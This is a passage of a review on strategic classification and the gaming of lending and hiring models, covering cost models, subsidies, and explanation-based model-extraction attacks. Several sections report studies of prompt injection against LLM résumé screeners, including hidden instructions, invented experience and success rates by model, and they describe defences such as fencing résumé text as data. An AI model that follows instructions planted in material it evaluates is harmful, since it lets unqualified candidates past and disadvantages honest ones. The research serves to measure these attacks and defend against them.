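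The burden may also be unequal. Suppose a second group of applicants is just as creditworthy but has to pay $600 to hide 10 points of debt, perhaps because fewer of them have relatives who can lend them money. A member of this group who scores 0.5 would have to pay $1,125 to reach a bar of 2.0, which is more than the loan is worth to her, so she gives up. She would have to pay $125 more than the honest applicant in the first group at a bar of 1.0, and $375 more at a bar of 2.0. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the bar never narrows this gap when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's.

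How much this applicant adds to the cost of the rule depends on the measure. Milli and colleagues would include the $1,125 she needed, although she never spent it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only the effort that qualified people actually make, so she adds nothing, even though she lost a loan she deserved.

Groups can also start from different scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Under a higher cutoff, creditworthy Black applicants therefore have to do more on average to qualify than creditworthy white applicants, even if each extra point takes everyone the same effort. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how much effort it takes to raise them, so the case study doesn't show how much effort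 people made or how many gamed their scores.

### Predicting how applicants will respond

A lender can set the right cutoff only if it knows what it costs applicants to change their features. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for separable costs, where each set of features has a cost and moving from one set to another costs the difference between them. In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it rewards owning books, parents can buy books that no one reads, and going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. When costs are separable, the school only has to choose a cutoff on the cost of an applicant's features. For each person in the training data, the algorithm finds the highest cutoff that person would find worth reaching. It then tests all these cutoffs and keeps the one that produces the fewest errors.

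*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under this assumption, moving between any two sets of features must be free in at least one direction. For example, if one applicant has a high income and high debts and another has a low income and low debts, at least one of them must be able to acquire the other's figures at no cost, which seems unrealistic.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve many other notoriously hard problems. This holds even if the decision-maker already knows the correct decision for everybody. The result describes the worst case, and the lender in the example could find its bar with one multiplication. But a lender with a more complicated model may struggle even to work out how one applicant would respond. According to Geary,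 Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, this difficulty is a main reason most methods cover only linear models. They propose a way to calculate best responses to non-linear models.

Knowing the exact cost of changing each input may matter less than the theory implies. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when their cost estimates were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. The cost is unusually clear for spammers, however, because a message is useless to them without the link it is meant to spread. The cost to a borrower of hiding a debt is harder to estimate.

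The lender could instead give less weight to the figure that people game. If it halved the weight on debt, hiding debt could add at most 1.0 to an applicant's score, down from 2.0. But the debt ratio helps to predict who will repay, so the lender would make more mistakes about honest applicants. Checking the figures may avoid this trade-off. In an example from *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), the same person switches from faking an asset to earning a credential when the chance of detection rises from 5% to 40%.

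### Rewarding real improvement

Shrivastava and colleagues assume that changing a feature can improve a person's real chance of a good outcome. They show that, with a single feature, the most accurate bar lies between the naive bar and the one that treats every change as gaming. A bar of 2.0 is therefore too strict if some of the applicants who lower their debt ratios really become safer.

An obvious alternative is to use only features that cause the outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) makes this precise by comparing people's true outcomes before and after they respond to a rule. The rule encourages improvement if the average outcome gets better, and gaming if it doesn't. In the paper's example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This raises skill if contributing makes people better programmers,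 but not if good programmers simply tend to contribute more. Past data on skill and contributions could look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which. Suppose a method could always find such a rule when one existed. To test whether contributions cause skill, someone could use it to look for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. The method would find one if contributions cause skill and fail if they don't. Observational data can't always show what causes what, so no method can always find such a rule from those data alone. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes two ways researchers have tried to get around this: experimenting with the rule as applicants arrive, and using differences between published rules as natural experiments.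 Both come from work on predicting numbers and may not carry over to yes-or-no decisions.

Knowing which features affect the outcome isn't enough to predict whether a rule will encourage improvement, because applicants make whichever changes are easiest. Miller and colleagues describe a rule that uses only a feature with no effect on the outcome and still encourages improvement. For example, an employer that rewards a certificate will get more skilled applicants if learning the material is the easiest way to pass the test. In the loan model, by contrast, a borrower's debts probably do affect whether she repays, but hiding them may be easier than paying them off.

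Suppose it costs $700 to pay off 10 points of debt for good and $400 to hide them. Both produce the same recorded ratio, so an applicant who cares only about this loan will hide the debt, whatever cutoff or weights the lender chooses.

A subsidy that applies only to real improvement could make it cheaper than manipulation. If paying off a debt costs $700 and manipulation costs $400, the subsidy would have to cover more than $300 of the debt. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) analyses subsidies that lower the cost of genuine improvement but leave the cost of manipulation unchanged. As the subsidy grows, the social cost to both of the groups studied approaches zero, and so does the difference between them.

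*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves that subsidising the cost of changing features can leave both an advantaged and a disadvantaged group worse off on average, because the subsidy also makes gaming cheaper and the decision-maker responds with a stricter rule. In the loan model, if hiding 10 points cost $200 instead of $400, gaming could add up to 4.0 to a score, and the lender would raise its bar to 4.0. An honest applicant who scored 0.5 and had enough debt to hide would then pay $875 to reach it, $125 more than before the subsidy.

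### Several rounds of screening

Repeated decisions can encourage people to improve rather than game the test, because real improvement lasts and a faked figure has to be faked again. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* studies a ladder of tests with rising rewards, on which people move up when they pass and down when they fail. A unit of improvement costs c⁺ and a unit of gaming costs c⁻. A share γ of any improvement survives to the next round, and people value a dollar in the next round at β dollars today. Each unit of improvement now reduces the improvement needed in the next round by γ units, so its long-run cost is (1 − βγ)c⁺. If this is more than c⁻, no sequence of tests will make anyone improve.

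With the loan figures, c⁺ is $700 and c⁻ is $400. If 80% of an improvement lasts and people discount the next round by 10%, the long-run cost of improving is 0.28 × $700 = $196, and improving honestly can be the better choice. If they discount the next round by half, the cost rises to 0.6 × $700 = $420, which is more than c⁻, so they will always game. The approach is therefore least likely to work for people who need money urgently.

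The height of the bars matters too. In a version with one bar and two levels, when the bar is in a middle range, people close to it improve, people further away cheat, and people far below it do nothing. If the bar is higher, everyone within reach of it cheats. The paper proves that, under some conditions, a well-designed series of bars can lead people to any level by honest effort alone. A lender could try something similar by starting customers on small loans and offering larger ones as they repay. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, warn that a badly designed series can encourage gaming instead. Under some rules in their model, gaming is the best strategy and completely unqualified people reach very high levels.

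### Deciding partly by chance

Applicants in the loan model have a reason to game because a tiny increase in score at the bar turns certain refusal into certain approval. Suppose the lender refuses everyone below −1.25, approves everyone above 1.25, and raises the chance of approval steadily in between. Adding 1 to a score then costs an applicant $500 in hidden debt but raises the chance of approval by at most 0.4, which is worth $400, so nobody has a reason to game and honest applicants pay nothing.

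However, the lender now makes mistakes on purpose, refusing 30% of applicants who score 0.5 and approving 14% of those who score −0.9. It would also have to stop people from applying repeatedly until they were approved by chance, and explain to a creditworthy borrower that she was refused at random.

Randomness helps less in some settings where the decision-maker has to learn its rule from a stream of applicants. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) distinguish between announcing the randomly drawn rule before people respond and keeping the draw hidden, as in the loan example. Earlier work had shown that with hidden draws, the decision-maker's error rate may stay above that of the best fixed rule by a constant amount, however long it learns. With announced draws, it can bring that excess towards zero. Hutton and colleagues add that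 if some available rule would make no mistakes, announced draws can reduce errors in the short run, but over a long enough period they can't beat the lower limit on mistakes already known for non-random methods. These results assume an adversary who picks the most troublesome sequence of applicants, so ordinary lenders may do better.

### Applicants who miscalculate

Real people often fail to find their best response, even when they know the decision rule. For *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a relative on a college application. Each participant saw a bar chart of the true weights of either two or four features, such as a résumé and an interview, and divided 10 hours of preparation between them. Each additional hour spent on a feature produced a smaller gain than the one before.

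| Features | Weights | Participants who found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

When the features had unequal weights, people typically spent too little time on the most important one. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important feature, which was wasted effort. The stakes were imaginary and participants had only one attempt, so a determined applicant could probably do better. A broker who prepares hundreds of applications should come closer still to the best response.

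Applicants who game a rule badly can still hurt the lender. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a rule designed for rational applicants can fail. One is "over-defense", in which the decision-maker guards against changes that people don't make. Suppose applicants feel a dollar of cost as keenly as two dollars of benefit, a form of loss aversion. The $750 that the honest applicant needs to spend then feels like $1,500, so she doesn't pay, and the lender refuses her. With a bar of 2.0, the lender would refuse everyone who started between 0 and 1.0, all of whom it meant to approve.

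In "under-defense", people change more than a rational applicant would. Someone who starts at −0.2 must spend $1,100 to reach the approval threshold. If she overestimates the loan's value to her and pays anyway, the lender approves a borrower it meant to refuse. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that qualified people can fall short at the same time as unqualified people overshoot, and that a firm can then do worse than if everyone had calculated perfectly.

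People may also get better at gaming with time. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways to game Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest that a decision-maker could start near the naive bar and raise it gradually as knowledge of the rule spreads. This would spare honest applicants some of the burden in the early months, if the lender can tell how quickly people are learning.

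### Costs that depend on the rule

A rule can also change the price of gaming it. When US colleges stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell in later years, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, use this case to argue against treating costs as fixed. A lender that relies heavily on debt ratios might create a market for hiding debt. If competition cut the price from $400 to $200 per 10 points, a bar of 2.0 would let in people with starting scores as low as −2.0, just as the bar of 0 did at the old price.

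Alhanouti and colleagues propose choosing this year's rule with next year's costs in mind. The decision-maker knows today's costs and has a range of possible costs for the next round, which depends on the weights it chooses now. It picks the rule with the best total result over both rounds, assuming the worst costs in that range. In experiments based partly on college admissions data, this method was less accurate in the first round but had a lower total loss than a method that ignored how today's rule affects later costs. Part of the gain came from shifting later costs in a way that made gaming harder. The experiments simulated the applicants' responses, and the method needs an estimate of how prices react to a rule, which a lender might not have until it had changed its rule at least once.

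## What has been measured when people manipulate decision models

Much of the research on gaming relies on simulated applicants. Evidence about real applicants comes mainly from hiring, because job applicants write the whole document that the model reads and researchers can search it for tampering. Lending research includes many experiments on stored records and a large field experiment in which people had money at stake.

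### Hidden text in real résumés

An applicant can add text to a résumé that software reads but people don't see, for instance by making it the same colour as the page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for such text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant-tracking systems, which employers use to store applications, and went back to July 2019.

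The researchers built two detectors. A rule-based one looks for signs such as tiny type or a text colour close to the background, then asks a language model whether the applicant hid the text on purpose. An image-based one gives a model pictures of the pages along with the text that software extracts from the file, and asks what is missing from the pictures. Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés, and the researchers checked a sample by hand:

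| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Had deliberately hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Scaling up the results of these checks gives an estimate of about 724 résumés with hidden text, or 1.2%. The true figure could be higher, because even if 1% of the résumés that neither detector flagged contained hidden text, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of finding none in a sample of 100.

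Zhang and colleagues ran only the rule-based detector on the full collection. This cost about $20, compared with an estimated $2,680 for the other detector. It flagged 1.19% of the résumés from the matching product and 0.91% of those from the tracking systems. About one flag in seven is probably a false alarm, caused by text such as decoration or leftovers from file conversion, so about 1% is a reasonable estimate of the overall rate.

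In the tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025, although the number of affected résumés kept growing because more people applied. The share in the tracking systems was back to its earlier level by the end of 2025, even though the paper's abstract describes hidden text as noticeably more common over the past one to two years. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall.

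In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was professional content, most often a list of skills and sometimes work experience or phrases copied from the job advert. This trick is older than language models, since it also works on software that searches for keywords. Hidden instructions to the model appeared in about one résumé in 900 from the matching product and one in 2,500 from the tracking systems, all in ordinary readable language. Zhang and colleagues found no text strings that had been optimised to sway a particular model, though researchers have developed such attacks.

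General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly on these résumés. Two caught 7% and 5% of the known cases. Another caught 87%, but fewer than one in a hundred of its flags were correct. These detectors look for suspicious wording, and a list of programming languages looks normal in a résumé. The comparison somewhat favours the two new detectors, because both had already found all the known cases.

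The differences between groups of applicants were so small that an employer would learn almost nothing about an individual from them. In the matching product, the rate of hidden text was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for people with a bachelor's. It was 0.56% for people with doctorates, but that represents only seven résumés. Entry-level and executive candidates hid text more often than average, and managers least often. Technology workers accounted for the most cases, mainly because so many of them applied.

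### One added sentence in a ranking of ten

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how much adding text to a résumé can improve a candidate's ranking. They asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. One candidate's résumé contained an extra sentence, which either praised the candidate in general terms or instructed the model to favour them. Neither sentence mentioned a new qualification. In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In a mixed pool, half had five years and half had ten.

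The table shows the average number of places gained, with the share of rounds in which the candidate moved up in brackets.

| Candidate with the sentence | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Stronger, mixed pool | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
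| Weaker, mixed pool | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Among ten equal candidates, the average place is 5.5, so a candidate can gain at most 4.5 places on average. Either sentence therefore moved a candidate almost to the top of DeepSeek's ranking.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that added text is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, but occasionally lets a weaker candidate overtake a stronger one. The DeepSeek results look worse. If the model normally ranks the five stronger candidates first, the weaker ones average eighth place, and a gain of 6.5 places would move one of them to first or second. Stronger candidates gained less, largely because they had little room to rise.

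The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence. In the equal pool, it was close to zero for DeepSeek once about eight of the ten candidates had added it. This is partly because the average gain in a ranking must be zero if everyone adds the sentence. An employer that accepts everyone above a fixed score would not have this protection, since all the candidates who added the sentence could pass.

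Few real applicants face that much competition from others who hide text. If 1% of applicants hide text, one who does so in a pool of ten has less than a 10% chance of competing with another who does. Current conditions are therefore close to those in which the trick worked best. However, the experiment covered only one job and measured quality only by years of experience.

### Which hidden text changes a model's answer

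Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used real LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. They had a range of language models label 150 pairs of candidates and jobs as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and then added hidden text to the profiles. An attack succeeded if it raised the candidate's label. Two of the models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning set to the minimum, were far easier to fool than the rest:

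| Hidden text | Success on ten other model settings | Success on GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the job advert | 7–23% | 82–94% |
| Instructions to the model | 8–39% | 83–92% |
| Invented experience | 17–46% | 97–100% |
| False changes to the job's requirements | 33–98% | 96–100% |

With reasoning set to high, attempts to manipulate GPT-5 Mini succeeded far less often, between 9% and 38% of the time. An employer that turns reasoning off to save money may therefore make its screening much easier to manipulate.

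Keywords, the kind of hidden text applicants use most, were the least effective kind on most of the models. They may work better in practice than in these tests, because many employers' systems sort résumés into fields and match keywords before a language model makes any judgement. Some of the successes may also be due to chance, since a model can label the same résumé differently on different runs.

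Three people with hiring experience also judged 61 of the pairs and unanimously rejected 19. Without hidden text, the models also rejected 95% of those 19, but with it they upgraded the candidate 42% of the time. This is the best evidence that hidden text can get clearly unsuitable people past a model, though it comes from only 19 pairs.

Honest applicants' results already depend a good deal on the luck of which model or person judges them. On 463 pairs with no hidden text, one model accepted 80% of candidates and another accepted 20%. The three human judges agreed on whether to accept or reject in only 41% of their cases.

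### Defences and their cost to honest applicants

A screening model receives the employer's instructions and the candidate's résumé as one stretch of text. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) attributes the model's vulnerability to how the software joins the two. If the software simply pastes the résumé after the instructions, nothing marks where the employer's words end, and the model may follow a sentence from the candidate as if the employer had written it, whether or not that sentence is hidden from human readers.

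Barach's main defence puts the résumé between two markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as material to judge, never as instructions. The software first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so that a candidate can't end the block early. Barach tested this defence, along with several filters, on 104 invented résumés. Of these, 72 contained planted instructions, and half of those 72 used wording chosen to evade the filters.

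Barach scored each attack by comparing the model's decision on the résumé with planted text to its decision on the same résumé without it. An attack counted as a success if the model followed the planted instruction, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the candidate moved into the top category. Simply counting planted instructions would have included harmless ones as successes.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
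|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting phrases that look like instructions | 61% |
| Removing invisible content | 33% |
| All filters together | 17% |
| Fence alone | 0% |

The screener was a simple program that Barach wrote to follow instructions outside the fence and ignore those inside it, so the fence was bound to work. The zero therefore doesn't show that the fence would stop every attack on a real model. Barach acknowledges this and expects the fence to work only partly on real language models.

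The fence also doesn't stop hidden keywords, because the applicant wants the model to read them as ordinary résumé content. Giving the model only the text a person would see on the page does stop them. Since most hidden text in real résumés consists of such keywords, this may be the more useful defence in practice, despite its weaker result in the table. Neither method helps against a false claim in the visible text, which the employer has to check some other way.

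Barach's detector caught 68 of the 72 instructions planted in résumés and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. The four it missed were all reworded and left visible. A candidate who knows about the filters could try the same, but a recruiter who opened the file would see the instruction. That is no protection if the software has already rejected everyone else and nobody reads the winning résumés closely.

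Mu and colleagues tested defences on a real model. One was an instruction to reject anyone who tried to cheat. Another was extra training to recognise instructions that don't belong in the text.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Candidates accepted when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46% |
| Warning | 32% | 34% |
| Extra training | 27% | 36% |
| Both | 16% | 27% |

With both defences, the model rejected about two in five of the honest candidates it would otherwise have accepted. At these rates, if 10,000 people applied and 100 of them hid text, the two defences together would stop about 26 attacks and turn away about 1,900 honest applicants, though some of those may have been poor matches anyway. The rule-based detector from the hireEZ study would wrongly flag about 18 honest applicants in the same pool. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead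 of rejecting them automatically, which would reduce the harm further.

### Altered records in credit data

Credit models usually work on a table of figures, and researchers have found ways to alter these until the decision changes. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the model's decisions. The attack ranks the inputs by SHAP value, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the prediction, then adjusts the most influential ones in up to ten steps. Estimating SHAP values usually takes many additional runs of the model, so the number of steps understates the number of queries.

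On a public data set of credit card applications, the attack changed the decision in 95.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The eight models included logistic regression, a single decision tree and several large ensembles of trees. An earlier black-box attack on the same data had succeeded in 32% to 86% of cases. The new attack's 100% result was against a language model that got only 53% of the original cases right, which is little better than guessing.

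These rates are weak evidence of what an applicant could do, because the attack checks only that each altered value is of an allowed type and within an allowed range. In the loan example, changing the refused applicant's income from $40,000 to $42,000 and her enquiries from two to zero would raise her score to exactly 0, enough for approval. Both values are ordinary, but she can't delete the enquiries because they come from a credit bureau, and the lender may ask for payslips to check her income. Kazoom and colleagues themselves warn that larger steps risk unrealistic changes.

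A high success rate also doesn't by itself show that a lender is vulnerable. Any refused applicant in the loan example could get approval with a high enough income, as a credit model should allow, so an attack that could change income freely would succeed every time. To test for vulnerability, a researcher would have to limit the attack to figures that applicants control and the lender doesn't verify, and count only refusals that become approvals. The rates reported here cover nearly the whole test set, so they seem to include approvals turned into refusals, which no applicant wants.

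### Paying people in Kenya to beat a rule

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment, several years older than the résumé studies, on how real people respond to a decision rule. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how the owners used their phones. The app imitated digital credit, small loans popular in Kenya for which lenders estimate creditworthiness from phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to its guesses about characteristics such as their income or intelligence.

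Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, the app offered a participant a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as a few shillings for each call received, and the researchers used people's responses to estimate the cost of changing that behaviour. In their model, n extra actions in a week cost a typical person ½cn², where c depends on the behaviour. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* puts c at about 0.035 cents for sending texts and 0.48 cents for making calls. Ten extra texts in a week therefore take about 2 cents' worth of effort, and ten extra calls about 24 cents' worth. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, and people who considered themselves good with technology found it easier to change their behaviour.

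They then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some people faced an ordinary rule, fitted to data from weeks when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. Others faced a robust rule, which put less weight on behaviours that were easy to fake. The researchers also varied what people knew. Some were told only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the exact formula and sliders that showed how much they would earn if they made more calls or sent fewer texts.

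Showing people the formula made the ordinary rule's predictions 23% worse. It made the robust rule's predictions about 8% worse in the 2020 paper and 9.3% worse in a revised version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). Based on the revised figures, the robust rule removed an estimated 59% of the loss caused by transparency, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 95%.

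This is much better evidence about gaming than the altered credit records, because real people had to make the changes and could decide whether the money was worth the effort. It also suggests a lender could publish a simple rule without making it useless. However, the researchers invited people to manipulate the app, so the results don't show how many borrowers would do so unprompted. The payments were similar in size to a typical digital loan, and people might try much harder for a mortgage. The app also predicted income and intelligence, and nobody had a loan to repay.

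A lender building a robust rule would need its own estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change. Asking people is cheaper than running an experiment, but the answers were inaccurate. In the experiment, the difficulty of changing behaviour, c, was about 14 times as high for calls as for texts, while survey answers put it at only 1.4 times as high. Rough estimates may still be good enough, because the researchers' model predicted that a published rule for predicting income would have a typical error of $3.88 if it ignored gaming, $3.64 if it used the survey answers and $3.59 if it used the experimental estimates. The three approaches performed almost equally when predicting intelligence.

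### How much harm manipulation does

The hireEZ figures measure how often applicants hide text, and the laboratory tests measure how often hidden text changes a model's answer. Neither measures how many people got jobs they shouldn't have, or who lost out as a result.

Combining the two gives a rough estimate. Of 10,000 applicants, about 100 would hide text, with perhaps 90 hiding keywords and 10 hiding instructions. At the success rates that Mu and colleagues found on most models, between 7 and 24 of those 100 would get a better label as a result. On the two most vulnerable models, between 82 and 94 would. Some of these applicants would have been good candidates anyway, and others would fail at interview. Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring decisions and chose not to test attacks on live systems, so they could not tell how often hidden text had worked.

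The evidence of harm is better where money is involved. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Colombia, where officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the country's health and social security budget.

The researchers also cite a 2015 news report about a digital lender. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study the lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rules, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. One attacker caused that loss, so a low rate of cheating among applicants doesn't show that a lender is safe.

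## What explanations and published criteria give away

The fraudster with the 30 SIM cards had only the lender's approvals to learn from. A lender that explains its refusals helps fraudsters learn faster, and some kinds of explanation help them more than others. Lenders often have to give explanations, because the law entitles applicants to reasons.

### Attributions and gradients

A feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered a score compared with a reference case. Suppose the lender in the loan example compares applicants with the average borrower at the approval line, who has an income of $60,000, a debt ratio of 35% and 1.25 recent enquiries. The refused applicant's score of −0.9 then splits into −1.0 for her income, +0.4 for her debt ratio and −0.3 for her enquiries.

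If the lender publishes these figures, a copier can submit a second application with an income of $50,000, a debt ratio of 20% and one enquiry. The attributions become −0.5, +1.2 and +0.1. The income attribution has risen by 0.5 for an extra $10,000, so the weight on income is 0.5. The same comparison gives −0.8 for debt and −0.4 for enquiries. The copier can therefore work out every weight from two queries, and the constant from the score, whereas she needed four queries with probabilities alone. For a linear model with 100 inputs, she would still need only two queries with attributions, compared with 101 using probabilities alone.

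A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. For the loan score, it is the list of weights, so one answer is enough to copy the score. Gradients also speed up the copying of neural networks. In a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz and colleagues describe a copier of a handwritten-digit network that reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. However, a gradient for a digit picture contains one number for each of its 784 pixels, so the ten answers held 7,840 numbers. In another study, a copier with no real pictures needed 2.5 million gradient queries to reach 81% accuracy on small colour photographs, and 20 million queries without gradients. A lender has little reason to send applicants raw gradients, so these attacks matter more for a vendor whose interface offers gradients to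 business customers.

Attributions can also reveal an applicant's data. Someone who knows the loan model's weights and reference case can intercept a letter giving −1.0 for income and work out that the applicant earns $40,000. Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker used its own queries to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then reconstructed other customers' inputs from their explanation reports. Lenders should therefore protect explanations as carefully as applications.

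### Why a counterfactual is worth more than a refusal

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision. A refusal alone shows only that one application falls on the wrong side of the approval line, and many different lines would fit that result. If the lender adds that an income of $58,000 would have been enough, the copier learns a point on the line without the 12 queries it took to find that point by bisection.

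A counterfactual that changes several inputs at once can reveal even more. Suppose the lender holds the number of enquiries fixed and reports the nearest application it would approve, counting $10,000 of income as equal to ten points of debt ratio. For the refused applicant, this is an income of $45,056 and a debt ratio of 21.9%. The shortest path to a straight approval boundary meets it at a right angle, so the two changes, 0.506 units of income and 0.809 units of debt, are in the same proportion as the weights, 0.5 and 0.8. One answer therefore gives both a point on the boundary and its slope. A second counterfactual, for an application with a different number of enquiries, reveals the rest of the model. Two explained refusals thus reveal as much as the 36 yes-or-no queries in the bisection example, provided the copier knows how the lender measures distance.

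Copiers can also use counterfactuals as extra training data for a surrogate. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which this gave about 93% fidelity on a census income data set after 1,000 queries. In another attack, the copier requests the counterfactual of each counterfactual to get points on both sides of the boundary.

When *From Counterfactuals to Trees* compared two ways of generating counterfactuals, surrogates usually learned more from approximate ones than from the closest possible ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. The closest counterfactual is most useful to a copier whose method exploits the fact that no smaller change to the input would have altered the decision.

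### Copying trees from counterfactuals

The same paper, first released in February 2025, introduced such a method for decision trees and ensembles of trees. The method treats the possible inputs as a box. The copier queries the centre of the box and asks for the nearest input within it that would get a different answer. If there is one, she cuts the box in two at the value that changed and repeats the procedure on each part. If there is none, every input in the box gets the same answer, and she moves on.

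The small tree refuses debt ratios above 40% and incomes below $30,000. The copier starts with incomes from zero to $100,000 and debt ratios from zero to 100%.

| Query | Box | Centre | Decision | Nearest different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | $50,000, 50% | Refuse | Debt ratio of 40% |
| 2 | Debt ratio above 40% | $50,000, 70% | Refuse | None |
| 3 | Debt ratio up to 40% | $50,000, 20% | Approve | Income just below $30,000 |
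| 4 | The same, income below $30,000 | $15,000, 20% | Refuse | None |
| 5 | The same, income of $30,000 or more | $65,000, 20% | Approve | None |

After five queries, she has an exact copy and knows that it is exact.

The researchers tried the method on random forests (a type of tree ensemble) trained on COMPAS, a data set of US criminal defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. Every copy matched its target perfectly.

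| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

On average, a forest with ten times as many nodes took only about 2.4 times as many queries, because the trees in larger forests overlap. Two earlier attacks that trained surrogates on counterfactuals used 3,000 queries and reached 98% to 100% fidelity on test data. The researchers chose 3,000 arbitrarily to give the surrogates time to converge, so this doesn't show that they needed 20 times as many queries as the newer attack.

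COMPAS is also an easy target because the version in the experiment had only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no. In the worst case, the number of boxes multiplies with each additional input, so a model that tests 20 inputs at one value each could require about two million queries. The attack also needs a service that finds the nearest counterfactual inside any box the copier chooses. *Cutpurse* points out that real explanation services rarely offer this. A refused borrower who gets one letter about her own file certainly can't make such queries.

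### How much the explanation contributes

An attack that uses explanations may succeed for other reasons. *Cutpurse* took apart an existing attack on models of tabular data to test whether the explanations helped. The attack used explanations from SHAP or LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the area around a case. By default, it first sorts each numerical input into four bands, so it might report that an income between $35,000 and $52,000 counted against approval. The attack used the explanations' ranking of inputs to choose which ones to change next, and the edges of LIME's bands to choose which values to try.

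Across 30 combinations of data set and model type, changing the inputs SHAP ranked highest worked no better on average than changing randomly chosen ones. LIME's band edges raised fidelity by 6.7 percentage points on average and by 41 in the best case. However, these edges are the quartiles of the data used to set up LIME, so they contain no information about the model. An attacker with similar data can calculate them without requesting any explanations.

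| What the attacker used | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | 68.8% |
| Predictions and the service's ranking | 69.6% |
| Predictions, ranking and the service's band edges | 76.3% |
| Predictions and the attacker's own band edges | 76.8% |
| The same, with better-placed queries | 80.1% |

Withholding the band edges would therefore stop the original attack from using them but give little protection against a rival lender, which could calculate edges from its own customers. It would protect more against attackers with unrepresentative data. Those with records from fewer than half of the model's classes got 5.4 points more fidelity with the service's edges than with their own. All these attackers also saw probabilities and trained a surrogate of the same type as the target.

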